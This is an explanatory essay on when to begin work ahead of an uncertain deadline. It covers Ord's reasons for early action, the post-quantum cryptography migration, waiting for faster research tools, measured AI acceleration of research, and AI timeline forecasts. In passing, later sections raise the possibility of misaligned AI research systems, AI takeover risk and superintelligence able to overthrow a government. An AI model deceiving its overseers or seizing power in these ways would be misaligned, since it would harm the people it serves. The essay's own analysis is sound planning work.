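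Such a search can't show whether early efforts usually fail or people rarely make them. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* draws this distinction explicitly. Only frequent failure would be evidence that early work has low relevance.

A better estimate starts with a defined group of projects and follows all of them. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study that did this with 101 papers published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals. Each paper clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in published randomized trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed clinical use when Ioannidis wrote, and one was in wide use.

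The 5% success rate doesn't measure relevance. Some of the findings that didn't succeed may have been wrong, which can also happen to late work, and others may have needed more time. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years between a basic discovery and the first highly cited human study, among discoveries that get that far. The rate also doesn't account for the size of each success, and one widely used treatment can make up for many failures.

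Estimating relevance would also require a comparison group of similar research done shortly before people needed it. If 20% of those projects had led to a licensed treatment, the early work's relevance would be about 25%, assuming successes in both groups were equally valuable. If only 6% had, its relevance would be over 80%, and starting early would explain few of the failures.

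## Work that builds later capacity and work that cannot be hurried

Early work is most likely to be misdirected when it addresses one specific question. Money, skills and willing colleagues are useful whichever question turns out to matter. In his 2014 essay, Ord therefore recommended that people trying to reduce existential risk spend more of the next decade building this capacity and leave more of the specialist research for later. He thought labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value, a gain about as large as the loss he expected from doing specific research too soon.

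He gave four reasons for working early: *course setting* (correcting the direction of a larger effort), *self-improvement* (lasting gains in ability), *growth* (gaining more people or money for later) and *serial depth* (the number of stages that must be done in sequence).

### The arithmetic of a delayed payoff

Capacity takes time to pay off, and the deadline may come first. If a project has its whole effect after t years,

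expected value = size of the payoff × chance that the deadline has not passed after t years

The book in *Broad timelines* has a one-in-five chance of being too late, so it is still worth writing if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. Under Ord's forecast, there is about a 56% chance that the deadline is more than ten years away, so a ten-year project has to do 1.8 times as much good as the alternative.

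Ord guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. His examples of slow projects include completing a PhD, founding a research field and rising through a large organisation.

The formula gives the same payoff the same value whenever the deadline comes. Under logarithmic returns, however, extra work matters more if the deadline is early. A project in the running example that yields nothing until after year 10 therefore has to produce 3.5 researcher-years of useful work for each researcher-year it uses.

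### Course setting

A change of course affects only the work that comes after it, so it does more good the earlier it happens. Ord imagined a community that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people in more general skills. The longer the community takes to notice, the more specialists have to retrain.

Suppose a review of priorities would make all later work in the running example 5% more useful. Doing the review now would raise useful effort by 5% in both scenarios. Under logarithmic returns, this adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success, about as much as 19 extra researcher-years done today. Doing it after year 10 would be too late for the early scenario and would improve only the last 900 researcher-years in the late one, so the gain falls to 0.5 points.

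These gains depend on knowing which course is better. A review done decades ahead can be as nearsighted as research done that early. If it has a 60% chance of making later work 5% more useful and a 40% chance of making it 5% less useful, it is worth only about three researcher-years. It may then be better to wait for evidence, as long as it will arrive well before the deadline.

### Self-improvement

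Someone who plans to get a university degree should usually do so early, because that leaves more years to use it. Ord's other examples were better time management, political influence and, for an organisation, greater efficiency or a lower risk of collapse. He limited the category to improvements that last and need little upkeep.

With a deadline hazard rate of 5% a year and linear returns, a year of training is worthwhile if it raises a person's output by more than 5% in every later year until the deadline. If returns are logarithmic and total effort grows by 10% a year, training has to raise output by more than 16%, because the same work adds less in later years. Time spent on upkeep reduces the gain.

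Improvements that fade have to be much larger than ones that last. If the benefit of a year spent gaining influence fades as fast as influence does in Cook and Corlouer's fund model, it has to start at 31% of a year's output under linear returns, or 43% under logarithmic returns. Political influence may therefore not belong on Ord's list unless it lasts much longer than it does in that model.

### Growth

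Growth differs from self-improvement because its gains can produce further gains. Money earns interest, and recruits can recruit others. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later labour. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to help those in poor countries. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord chose this example because it succeeded, so it shows that early work can produce many times as much later labour, but not how often it does.

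Compounding growth beats the deadline only if it is fast enough. Let γ be the growth rate of the capacity, h the deadline hazard rate and n the growth rate of total effort. Capacity that people build up for t years and then use is worth the following multiple of the same capacity used now:

linear returns: e^((γ − h)t)

logarithmic returns: e^((γ − h − n)t)

With a 5% hazard rate and total effort growing by 10% a year, waiting 20 years gives these results:

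| Growth of the capacity | Size after 20 years | Relative value, linear returns | Relative value, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (ordinary investment) | 1.8 times | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10% a year | 7.4 times | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 20% a year | 55 times | 20 | 2.7 |

In both cases, ordinary investment is worse than working now. A movement that grows by 10% a year grows faster than the hazard rate, but only as fast as everyone else's work, so under logarithmic returns waiting is still worse.

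Growth of 20% a year can't continue for long, because a movement first reaches the people who are easiest to interest. Suppose a movement has 100 researchers, is growing by 18% a year and will level off at 1,000. One extra researcher today brings the growth curve forward by about 20 days. This adds about 20 researcher-years by year 10, and no more than about 50 however late the deadline is. If growth of 18% continued forever, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model, the same recruit would add about 1,200 researcher-years by year 30.

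Ord suggested treating growth that will soon level off as self-improvement. His example was an organisation that goes from raising $10,000 a year to raising $1,000,000. If it would have reached the higher level anyway, early work only gets it there sooner. If it would otherwise have stayed small, the gain recurs every year until the deadline. Similarly, recruiting someone who would have joined two years later anyway adds only about two years of work.

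Movements can also collapse or drift. Ord warned that rapid growth might dilute a movement, change its core values or make it more likely to fall apart. A yearly chance of collapse has the same effect as a higher deadline hazard rate. A movement that grows by 30% a year with a 12% yearly risk of collapse has lower expected growth than one that grows by 20% with a 1% risk. Drift is harder to notice because membership may keep rising while fewer members work on the original problem.

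At some point, the recruits have to do the research. If the deadline is known and recruiting makes a group grow by 20% a year, the group does the most research in total when everyone recruits until five years before the deadline and then switches to research. If the deadline is unknown, its hazard rate is constant and returns are linear, recruiting is better for as long as the growth rate exceeds the hazard rate. A group that expected its growth never to slow would never do any research. It needs to decide in advance what growth rate is too low to justify further recruiting.

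### Why labour cannot be saved for the end

A funder who saves money to hire a large staff shortly before the deadline will usually achieve less than one who employs a few people for longer.

Suppose a team's yearly output is proportional to the square root of its size, so that a team of 25 produces five units a year and a team of 100 produces ten. With 100 person-years of labour, the smaller team produces 20 units over four years, while the larger team produces ten in one year. Producing 20 units in one year takes 400 people. In general, producing the same output in half the time takes four times the staff and twice the total labour.

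The smaller team is also safer if the deadline is uncertain. If the deadline comes after three years, the team will have produced 15 units, while a funder who was saving for the fourth year will have produced nothing.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding people to a late software project tends to make it later. New people need training, which takes time from those who already know the work. The manager has to divide the tasks again, which wastes some finished work. Coordination also becomes harder, because a team of five has ten pairs who may need to talk to each other and a team of ten has 45.

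In one of Brooks's examples, three people have four months to complete four equal stages, but the first stage takes two months instead of one. If the other estimates are right, nine person-months of work remain with two months left. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two complete only two person-months of work that month, which leaves seven for a team of five to do in the last month. The project is late even before counting the time needed to divide the tasks again.

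Serial depth sets a minimum time that extra staff cannot shorten, whereas the square-root rule alone would let a rich enough funder finish at any speed. Ord compared serial depth to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Suppose a project has stages that take four years in total regardless of staffing, followed by 40 person-years of work that people can divide freely. Ten people need eight years, 40 need five, and 1,000 need slightly more than four.

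The value of starting early depends on how a project's minimum time compares with the possible deadlines. In the running example, a project that takes at least ten years can be ready in both scenarios if it starts today, but a year's delay reduces its chance of being ready in time to 80%. A project that takes at least four years can start as late as year 6 without that loss and use what people learn before then.

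Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other reasons. He agreed that people shouldn't save all their research for the last possible year, but he didn't know how many years ahead they had to start. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. He also didn't know whether the benefit of starting early would outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem. Brooks's account doesn't settle this, because it concerns a single team that is already late. Lead times can be much longer when thousands of organisations have to adopt a solution after researchers find it.

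### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

The security of most online communication depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and a recipient check who signed a message. A large enough quantum computer could break the widely used methods, such as RSA. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for replacements, called *post-quantum* cryptography, which should resist such a computer.

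Most of the remaining work is adoption, and much of it has to happen in order. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* says companies must build the new algorithms into products, which organisations then buy and fit into their existing systems. NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard. If this one takes as long, it will end between 2034 and 2044.

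Waiting until the machine exists would be too late for many secrets, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later. Michele Mosca, a co-founder of the security company evolutionQ, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years that migration will take, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Information is at risk if

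x + y > z

The reason is that someone may send a message under the old encryption just before migration ends, y years from now, and it must stay secret for another x years. For example, if medical records must stay private for ten years and migration takes five, the machine must not arrive within 15 years.

Since nobody knows z, a yes-or-no answer is less useful than a probability:

chance of exposure = chance that z is less than x + y

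A survey of 26 experts by the Global Risk Institute suggests that if an attacker records a message today that must stay secret for ten years, the chance of exposure is roughly 28–49%. For a similar message sent under the old encryption and recorded five years from now, the chance is roughly 51–70%. Each year cut from the migration lowers the risk for the last messages sent under the old encryption by four or five percentage points. Migration cannot protect messages that attackers have already recorded.

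Signatures are different, because an attacker can't forge one until the machine exists. For most of them x is zero, so only the migration time matters. An important exception is a device that uses an old signature method to check its own software updates and can't switch to a newer method. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the US National Security Agency warned such devices may need costly replacement. Their migration lasts until the last one goes out of use.

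The survey averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. Each expert chose a range of probabilities, and the low and high averages use the lower and upper ends of those ranges. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, reports in a review of the Global Risk Institute survey that seven of the 26 experts gave a chance of 5% or less for the next ten years, while six gave more than 70%. The averages have also risen quickly. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gave 19–34% for a ten-year period. Ivezic cautions that part of the rise could be noise, since the sample is small and the ranges are wide.

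Newer evidence suggests an earlier date. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 the estimate was under one million, and Farkas (2026), in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*, reports a design that needs about 23,000 qubits of a special type. These figures measure the hardware an attack needs, not how soon anyone will build it. But Ivezic (2026), in *Aaronson Warns*, reports that hardware experts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows now expect a code-breaking machine by around 2029. *Quantum Horizon*, a June 2026 comparison, found that hardware models and expert surveys still gave conflicting estimates.

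The official schedules mostly assume more time than that:

| Who | What they plan to finish | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own migration | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange on priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures on priority systems | End of 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |
| EU critical infrastructure | Migration | End of 2030 |
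| Canadian federal departments | High-priority systems | End of 2031 |
| UK organisations | High-priority systems | 2031 |
| UK organisations | All systems | 2035 |

Google's date comes from MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. The British dates are recommendations and come from Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) describes a general phase-out that is also part of the American schedule. NIST's guidelines will allow the old public-key methods only at the user's own risk after 2030 and will prohibit them after 2035.

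NIST may soon move these dates earlier. On 3 December 2026, it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with critical and high-risk systems (NIST, 2026). It intends to publish a faster phase-out schedule but has not yet given new dates.

Hurrying has drawbacks even when it is the right choice. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had planned to recommend adopting post-quantum key exchange immediately but taking time to redesign protocols for post-quantum signatures, which are much larger than the old ones. He dropped the second recommendation because there would be no time for the redesign if migration had to end by 2029 instead of 2035.

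An organisation can also migrate to an algorithm that later turns out to be weak. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind two of the new standards. An internal version of its model Claude had discovered the algorithm. A panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes in use, the attack would need more computing power than known attacks, so neither standard is broken. The panel also recommended combining algorithms that depend on different kinds of mathematics.

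Security specialists advise organisations to build *cryptographic agility*, the ability to replace one algorithm with another without redesigning the rest of the system. This is a form of self-improvement in Ord's sense, since it stays useful whichever algorithm fails. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler, quoted in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, would judge an organisation's readiness by how quickly it can respond when the recommended algorithms change. Agility shortens y in Mosca's inequality for every later migration, but an organisation has to build it before it knows which algorithm it will need to replace.

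## Waiting for better research tools

Some tools improve without any effort from the researchers who use them. In the 1990s, a laboratory that waited a year to buy a computer got a faster one for the same price. Delaying a long calculation could therefore make sense even if nobody learned anything new about the problem in the meantime.

### The wait calculation

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out how long the delay should be. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a job would take N months on a machine bought today. If its owner waits s months before buying one, the job finishes after

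finish time = s + N · 2^(−s/18)

Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the run by ln(2)/18 of its length, or about 1/26. Waiting therefore saves time only while the run would still take more than 26 months. The owner should start a shorter job at once and delay a longer one until its run time has fallen to 26 months:

best wait = 26 · ln(N/26)

For a ten-year job, N is 120 and the best wait is 40 months (3.3 years). The run then takes 26 months, so the job finishes after 5.5 years instead of ten. Waiting somewhat too long does little harm. An owner who waits five years finishes after six, and one who waits 9.9 years still finishes within ten.

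The calculation assumes that the owner can afford only one machine, which is the reason to wait. Someone who could keep moving the job to the newest machine for free should start at once and would finish in 3.7 years.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to starships, which faster ships launched later may overtake. In his example, a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. If the speed of travel doubles every century, the voyagers should wait about 635 years and then travel for 145, arriving 780 years from now, according to the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). A crew that waited 690 years would travel for only 100 years but would arrive ten years later.

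The best wait depends heavily on the rate of improvement. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speed of vehicles doubled about every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, the best wait for Kennedy's trip falls from 635 years to 137, and waiting never helps with a journey that would already take less than about 22 years. Such a trend may not last. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation for computers, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

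Waiting can also stop the tools from improving. A reader of the blog Centauri Dreams recalled a calculation that took a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and would later have taken under two hours on a $400 home computer. But the reader had learned things in 1982 by writing and testing the program, and if every customer had waited, the sales that paid for faster computers would have collapsed. The wait calculation is therefore safer for one user of a technology than for everyone who might help develop it.

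### Adding a deadline

If the size of a job is known and only a finished result counts, a random deadline doesn't change how long it is best to wait, because the plan that finishes soonest also has the best chance of beating any deadline. With a deadline hazard rate of 5% a year, the ten-year job has a 76% chance of finishing in time if work starts after 3.3 years and a 61% chance if it starts at once.

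The best wait shrinks when the size of the job is unknown. Suppose the job could take anywhere from 0.1 to 65 years on today's machines, with a log-uniform distribution. The mean is again ten years. Without a deadline, a wait of 3.3 years minimizes the expected finish time. With one, the owner should choose the wait that gives the best chance of finishing before it:

| Deadline hazard rate per year | Best wait |
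|---|---|
| No deadline | 3.3 years |
| 2% | 3.1 years |
| 5% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 1.0 year |
| 12% or more | None |

The mean of ten years comes mostly from the longest possible jobs, which are the most likely to miss the deadline whatever the owner does. The median job takes only 2.5 years on today's machines. As the hazard rises, the owner should plan more for the jobs that can still finish in time, and a long wait could make those jobs miss the deadline.

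Research differs from these examples because researchers can change their tools during a project. If a team has nothing else useful to do, it should start now and adopt better tools as they appear. But if it has several projects, it has to decide which ones should wait for better tools.

### Which research to postpone

Suppose a researcher has two projects, each of which takes six months with today's tools. One is mostly engineering and the other mostly conceptual. In six months, new AI systems will make the engineering ten times faster and the conceptual work 1.2 times faster. Both projects take 11 months in total if the researcher does the engineering first, but only 6.6 months if the researcher does the conceptual work first.

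AI currently helps with some research tasks much more than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own work, estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years, but only if the tasks needed few new ideas and the results were easy to check. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the tasks would have to be more like hours or days long.

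Researchers have reason to postpone large engineering projects with clear goals, and to work now on questions where AI will help less. They also have reason to do early any work that later AI systems will depend on. For example, AI may be poor at deciding what counts as a good explanation of a neural network's behaviour, but once people settle on a definition, it could search for explanations that fit. A reply to the online essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* gives priority to problems that are hard to accelerate with AI now but could become easy to accelerate after a few years of work.

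Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. Research on ageing needs measurements of the same people over decades, and a faster analyst can't collect them any sooner.

This kind of planning relies on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which may be wrong. Conceptual work also often needs experiments to guide it, so a researcher who postponed all the engineering might do the conceptual work badly. Both are reasons to shift the mix of projects rather than drop any type of work.

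### The additive and multiplicative models

If AI will eventually do most of the research, work that people do beforehand might hardly matter. According to the essay, this depends on how human and AI research combine. In the *additive model*, a problem needs a certain amount of research, whether people or AI do it. In the *multiplicative model*, people increasingly direct and judge AI's research, and the better they understand the problem, the more useful work they get from AI.

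To see how far apart the models are, suppose people do 100 researcher-years of work before AI takes over, and the difficulty is log-uniform between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. In the multiplicative model, let the useful work done by AI be proportional to the work people did before it. One more researcher-year of human work then raises the chance of success as follows:

| Later work by AI, in researcher-years | Additive model (percentage points) | Multiplicative model (percentage points) |
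|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 900 | 0.0145 | 0.145 |
| 4,900 | 0.003 | 0.145 |

In the additive model, early human work becomes less valuable as AI does more. In the multiplicative model, an extra human year always raises the total by 1%, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model, so the value of that year stays the same under logarithmic returns. If the multiplicative model has even a 10% chance of being right, an extra year in the last row is worth about 0.017 percentage points, nearly six times the additive figure.

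One reader of the essay found language models useful only for questions whose answers they almost knew already, because they could then quickly spot wrong answers and check right ones. This gives some support to the multiplicative model. Another reader doubted that a shortage of people who can supervise AI research would hold it back for long. If AI learns to choose its own questions and check its own results, human understanding will no longer multiply its output. The multiplicative model is therefore more plausible for the first few years of AI-assisted research than for later ones, and it fits best where results are hard to check.

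### Unfinished research agendas

The same disagreement applies to research that people can't finish before a deadline. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that such work can still be worth doing even if powerful AI arrives soon, because people could direct future AI systems to continue an unfinished agenda. Without earlier work on the subject, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nesov's main examples were decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. He thought even research with no hope of practical use for decades could be a priority for this reason.

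The argument can hold even if the deadline is early, but only if there is time between the arrival of AI that can do the research and the date by which people need the results. People must also be able to trust the AI with the work. Several replies to Nesov objected that early research systems might be misaligned, in which case a half-finished theory would be of little use.

Another respondent accepted that some earlier thought is better than none but estimated that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research "by probably a factor of 10". Time spent on theory is taken away from work on systems that already exist or soon will. If the theory is on the wrong track, handing it to AI could also entrench the mistake. The respondent suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do.

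The reply gave no data for the factor of ten. Even if the factor is right, it doesn't settle the question, because the loss applies only if timelines are short. If the chance of short timelines is 50%, the research keeps 55% of its full value on average. If short timelines are certain, it keeps 10%, and a researcher should do it only if its full value is more than ten times that of the best short-term project.

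The replies also disagreed about who would decide what AI works on. One argued that the leaders of AI companies would control the computing power, so researchers should make their agendas credible to those leaders. Another predicted that outsiders would have access to nearly the same models and could run their own projects. So far there is some gap in access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's recent speed-up came from models it had not released.

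### Whether safety research will speed up later

Waiting for AI to help with safety research is riskier if AI first speeds up *capabilities research*, which makes AI systems more powerful. A 2026 forecast predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does.

The forecaster scored five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including how long the tasks are, how much insight they need and how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. The scores combined the forecaster's own ratings with those of three AI models. With the factors weighted by importance, capabilities research averaged 6.4 and safety research 5.2. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.0, mainly because progress is hard to verify. Improving the algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training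 a model, scored only 5.4 because experiments need a lot of computing power.

The forecaster spent about a week on the project and was unsure of the scores and weights, and the result is sensitive to both. Safety research scored much better on one factor, how far extra labour can speed up a field without extra computing power. Doubling that factor's weight almost closes the gap, bringing the averages to 6.0 and 5.9. The scores also don't translate into dates, so a difference of 1.2 points could mean a delay of a few weeks or several years. The forecaster acknowledged that AI might speed up all the areas at nearly the same time.

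If the forecast is right, the deadline hazard rate will rise before safety researchers get most of the benefit from better tools. They would then have less reason to wait than one would expect from overall AI progress.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

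METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. That would mean AI had raised the pace of progress by roughly 70%. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index covers well-specified tasks, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned the acceleration might not extend to messier ones.

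Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary far more:

- In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.
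- Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that it still implies more than a doubling of researchers' output if the code is as good as before, though some colleagues disagreed.
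- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a METR study that found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%. METR thought this figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The Decoder notes that a proper measurement would need a controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI, which is hard to organize.

### What the evidence implies for waiting

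These figures show how much AI already helps, and a researcher can get that help without waiting. The rule for waiting depends on ρ, the rate of improvement from now on. A survey by METR (2026) comes closest to measuring ρ, because METR asked people about three dates. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. The rise from 1.3 to 2 corresponds to a ρ of about 43% a year, and the rise from 2 to 2.5 to about 22%. METR suspected that the answers were too high, and its own staff gave lower ones than any other group.

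Even 22% is well above the rates that ordinary investment offers, but it doesn't always justify waiting, because better tools for everyone also make total effort grow faster. With a deadline hazard rate of 5% a year, a constant number of researchers and steady growth in their effectiveness, the comparison is:

| Returns to effort | Rate needed to justify waiting | Wait if ρ is 22%? |
|---|---|---|
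| Linear | 5% | Yes |
| Square-root | 16% | Yes |
| Logarithmic | 27% | No |

If the number of researchers also grows by 20% a year, the figure for square-root returns rises to 26%, and waiting is no longer worthwhile in that case either. Some safety teams are growing much faster. At OpenAI, researchers' documented time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026.

The survey covers technical work in general. For safety research, ρ may be lower, especially where results are hard to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much as its benchmarks suggest.

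The rule also assumes that better tools and the deadline are independent. This is a poor assumption when the danger comes from AI, because the progress that improves the tools also brings the deadline closer. If AI makes safety research ten times faster for the last six months before the deadline, those months will produce as much work as five years at today's pace. A researcher who starts now can still use the faster tools when they arrive, and will know the subject better by then. A funder who saves money for those six months may not be able to spend it in time.

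## The dispute over which AI timelines to plan for

People who work on AI safety have to divide their effort between preparing for powerful AI that arrives within a year or two and preparing for powerful AI that arrives a decade or more from now. They disagree about *timelines*, their forecasts of when it will arrive, and about *leverage*, the expected effect of one's work if a particular scenario comes true. A scenario's weight in planning is its probability multiplied by its leverage, so people who share a forecast can still plan for different dates.

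### Current forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give some of the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November revision of its forecasts. They consider a *superhuman AI researcher* to exist once an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers that milestone a little less likely than not in 2027. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) reports that Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a forecast for superintelligence on the podcast.

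Other forecasters expect more time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave his median estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Scott Alexander gave his in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. Ord's distribution, from March 2026, is the broadest.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
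| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | Median 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt | AI that beats all humans on the job | Median about 2033 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |

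The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. Alexander thinks AI could easily take ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. The earliest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2028 would lower the 35–65% range to 28–52%.

The main evidence behind the November revision is METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's progress had sped up about 1.9 times. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Lifland and colleagues. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, with a range of 1.24 to 2.6. The low end is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating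 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The central estimate was a surprise, because even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate from this evidence when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This range is narrower than Ord's, but most of the methods extrapolate recent trends, so they would all be wrong if those trends broke.

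Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts are already too high. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not released enough detail, while the AI Futures Project relied mostly on METR's study of Anthropic. The two arguments therefore use data mostly from different companies, and about different kinds of task.

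The forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Anyone choosing a project that lasts several years should expect the forecast to change again before they finish.

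### Planning for a broad distribution

Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates instead of having short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many experts' own forecasts are also broad. In March, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. He put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the probability.

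Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for an early arrival. He thinks people already working on AI safety hedge strongly against one, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. They may therefore neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

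Ord acknowledges that he doesn't know how the field divides its work across timelines. Even a full count could mislead, because work for an early deadline has to come first. A scenario with only a 20% chance could deserve 60% of the first decade's work, as in the earlier example of a team of constant size. The field could therefore be hedging sensibly even if most current work assumes short timelines.

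A later arrival of AI also changes which plans make sense. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, a financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies, and China may be making its own advanced chips. Ord concludes that people who take such a date seriously should rely less on plans tailored to today's companies and politicians, and should avoid claims that would discredit them if AI took longer than expected.

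Zvi, who expects powerful AI much sooner, asks for something similar. He rejects any plan that would be too late if powerful AI arrived in 2027, and any plan that relies on a 2027 arrival with no fallback. Few projects could pass both tests on their own, but a field's projects could pass them together.

### The value of success at different dates

In January 2026, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought argued that short timelines do not clearly offer more leverage. They set probability aside and compared three dates for the full automation of AI research:

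- **By the end of 2027.** An American company leads, progress speeds up very suddenly, and governments have barely adapted to AI.
- **By the end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, and society has had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above.
- **By the end of 2045.** China is as likely to lead as the United States, and progress after automation is slower.

They then separated two ways of doing good:

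value of reducing takeover risk = fall in the risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

value of improving the future = rise in its value × chance that AI does not take over

People who argue for planning around short timelines usually compare only how much they could reduce the risk under each timeline. MacAskill and Taylor also considered how valuable the saved future would be. They assumed that a future must pass four tests to be worth much, and each gave their own estimate of the chance that a future passes each test if it has passed the earlier ones.

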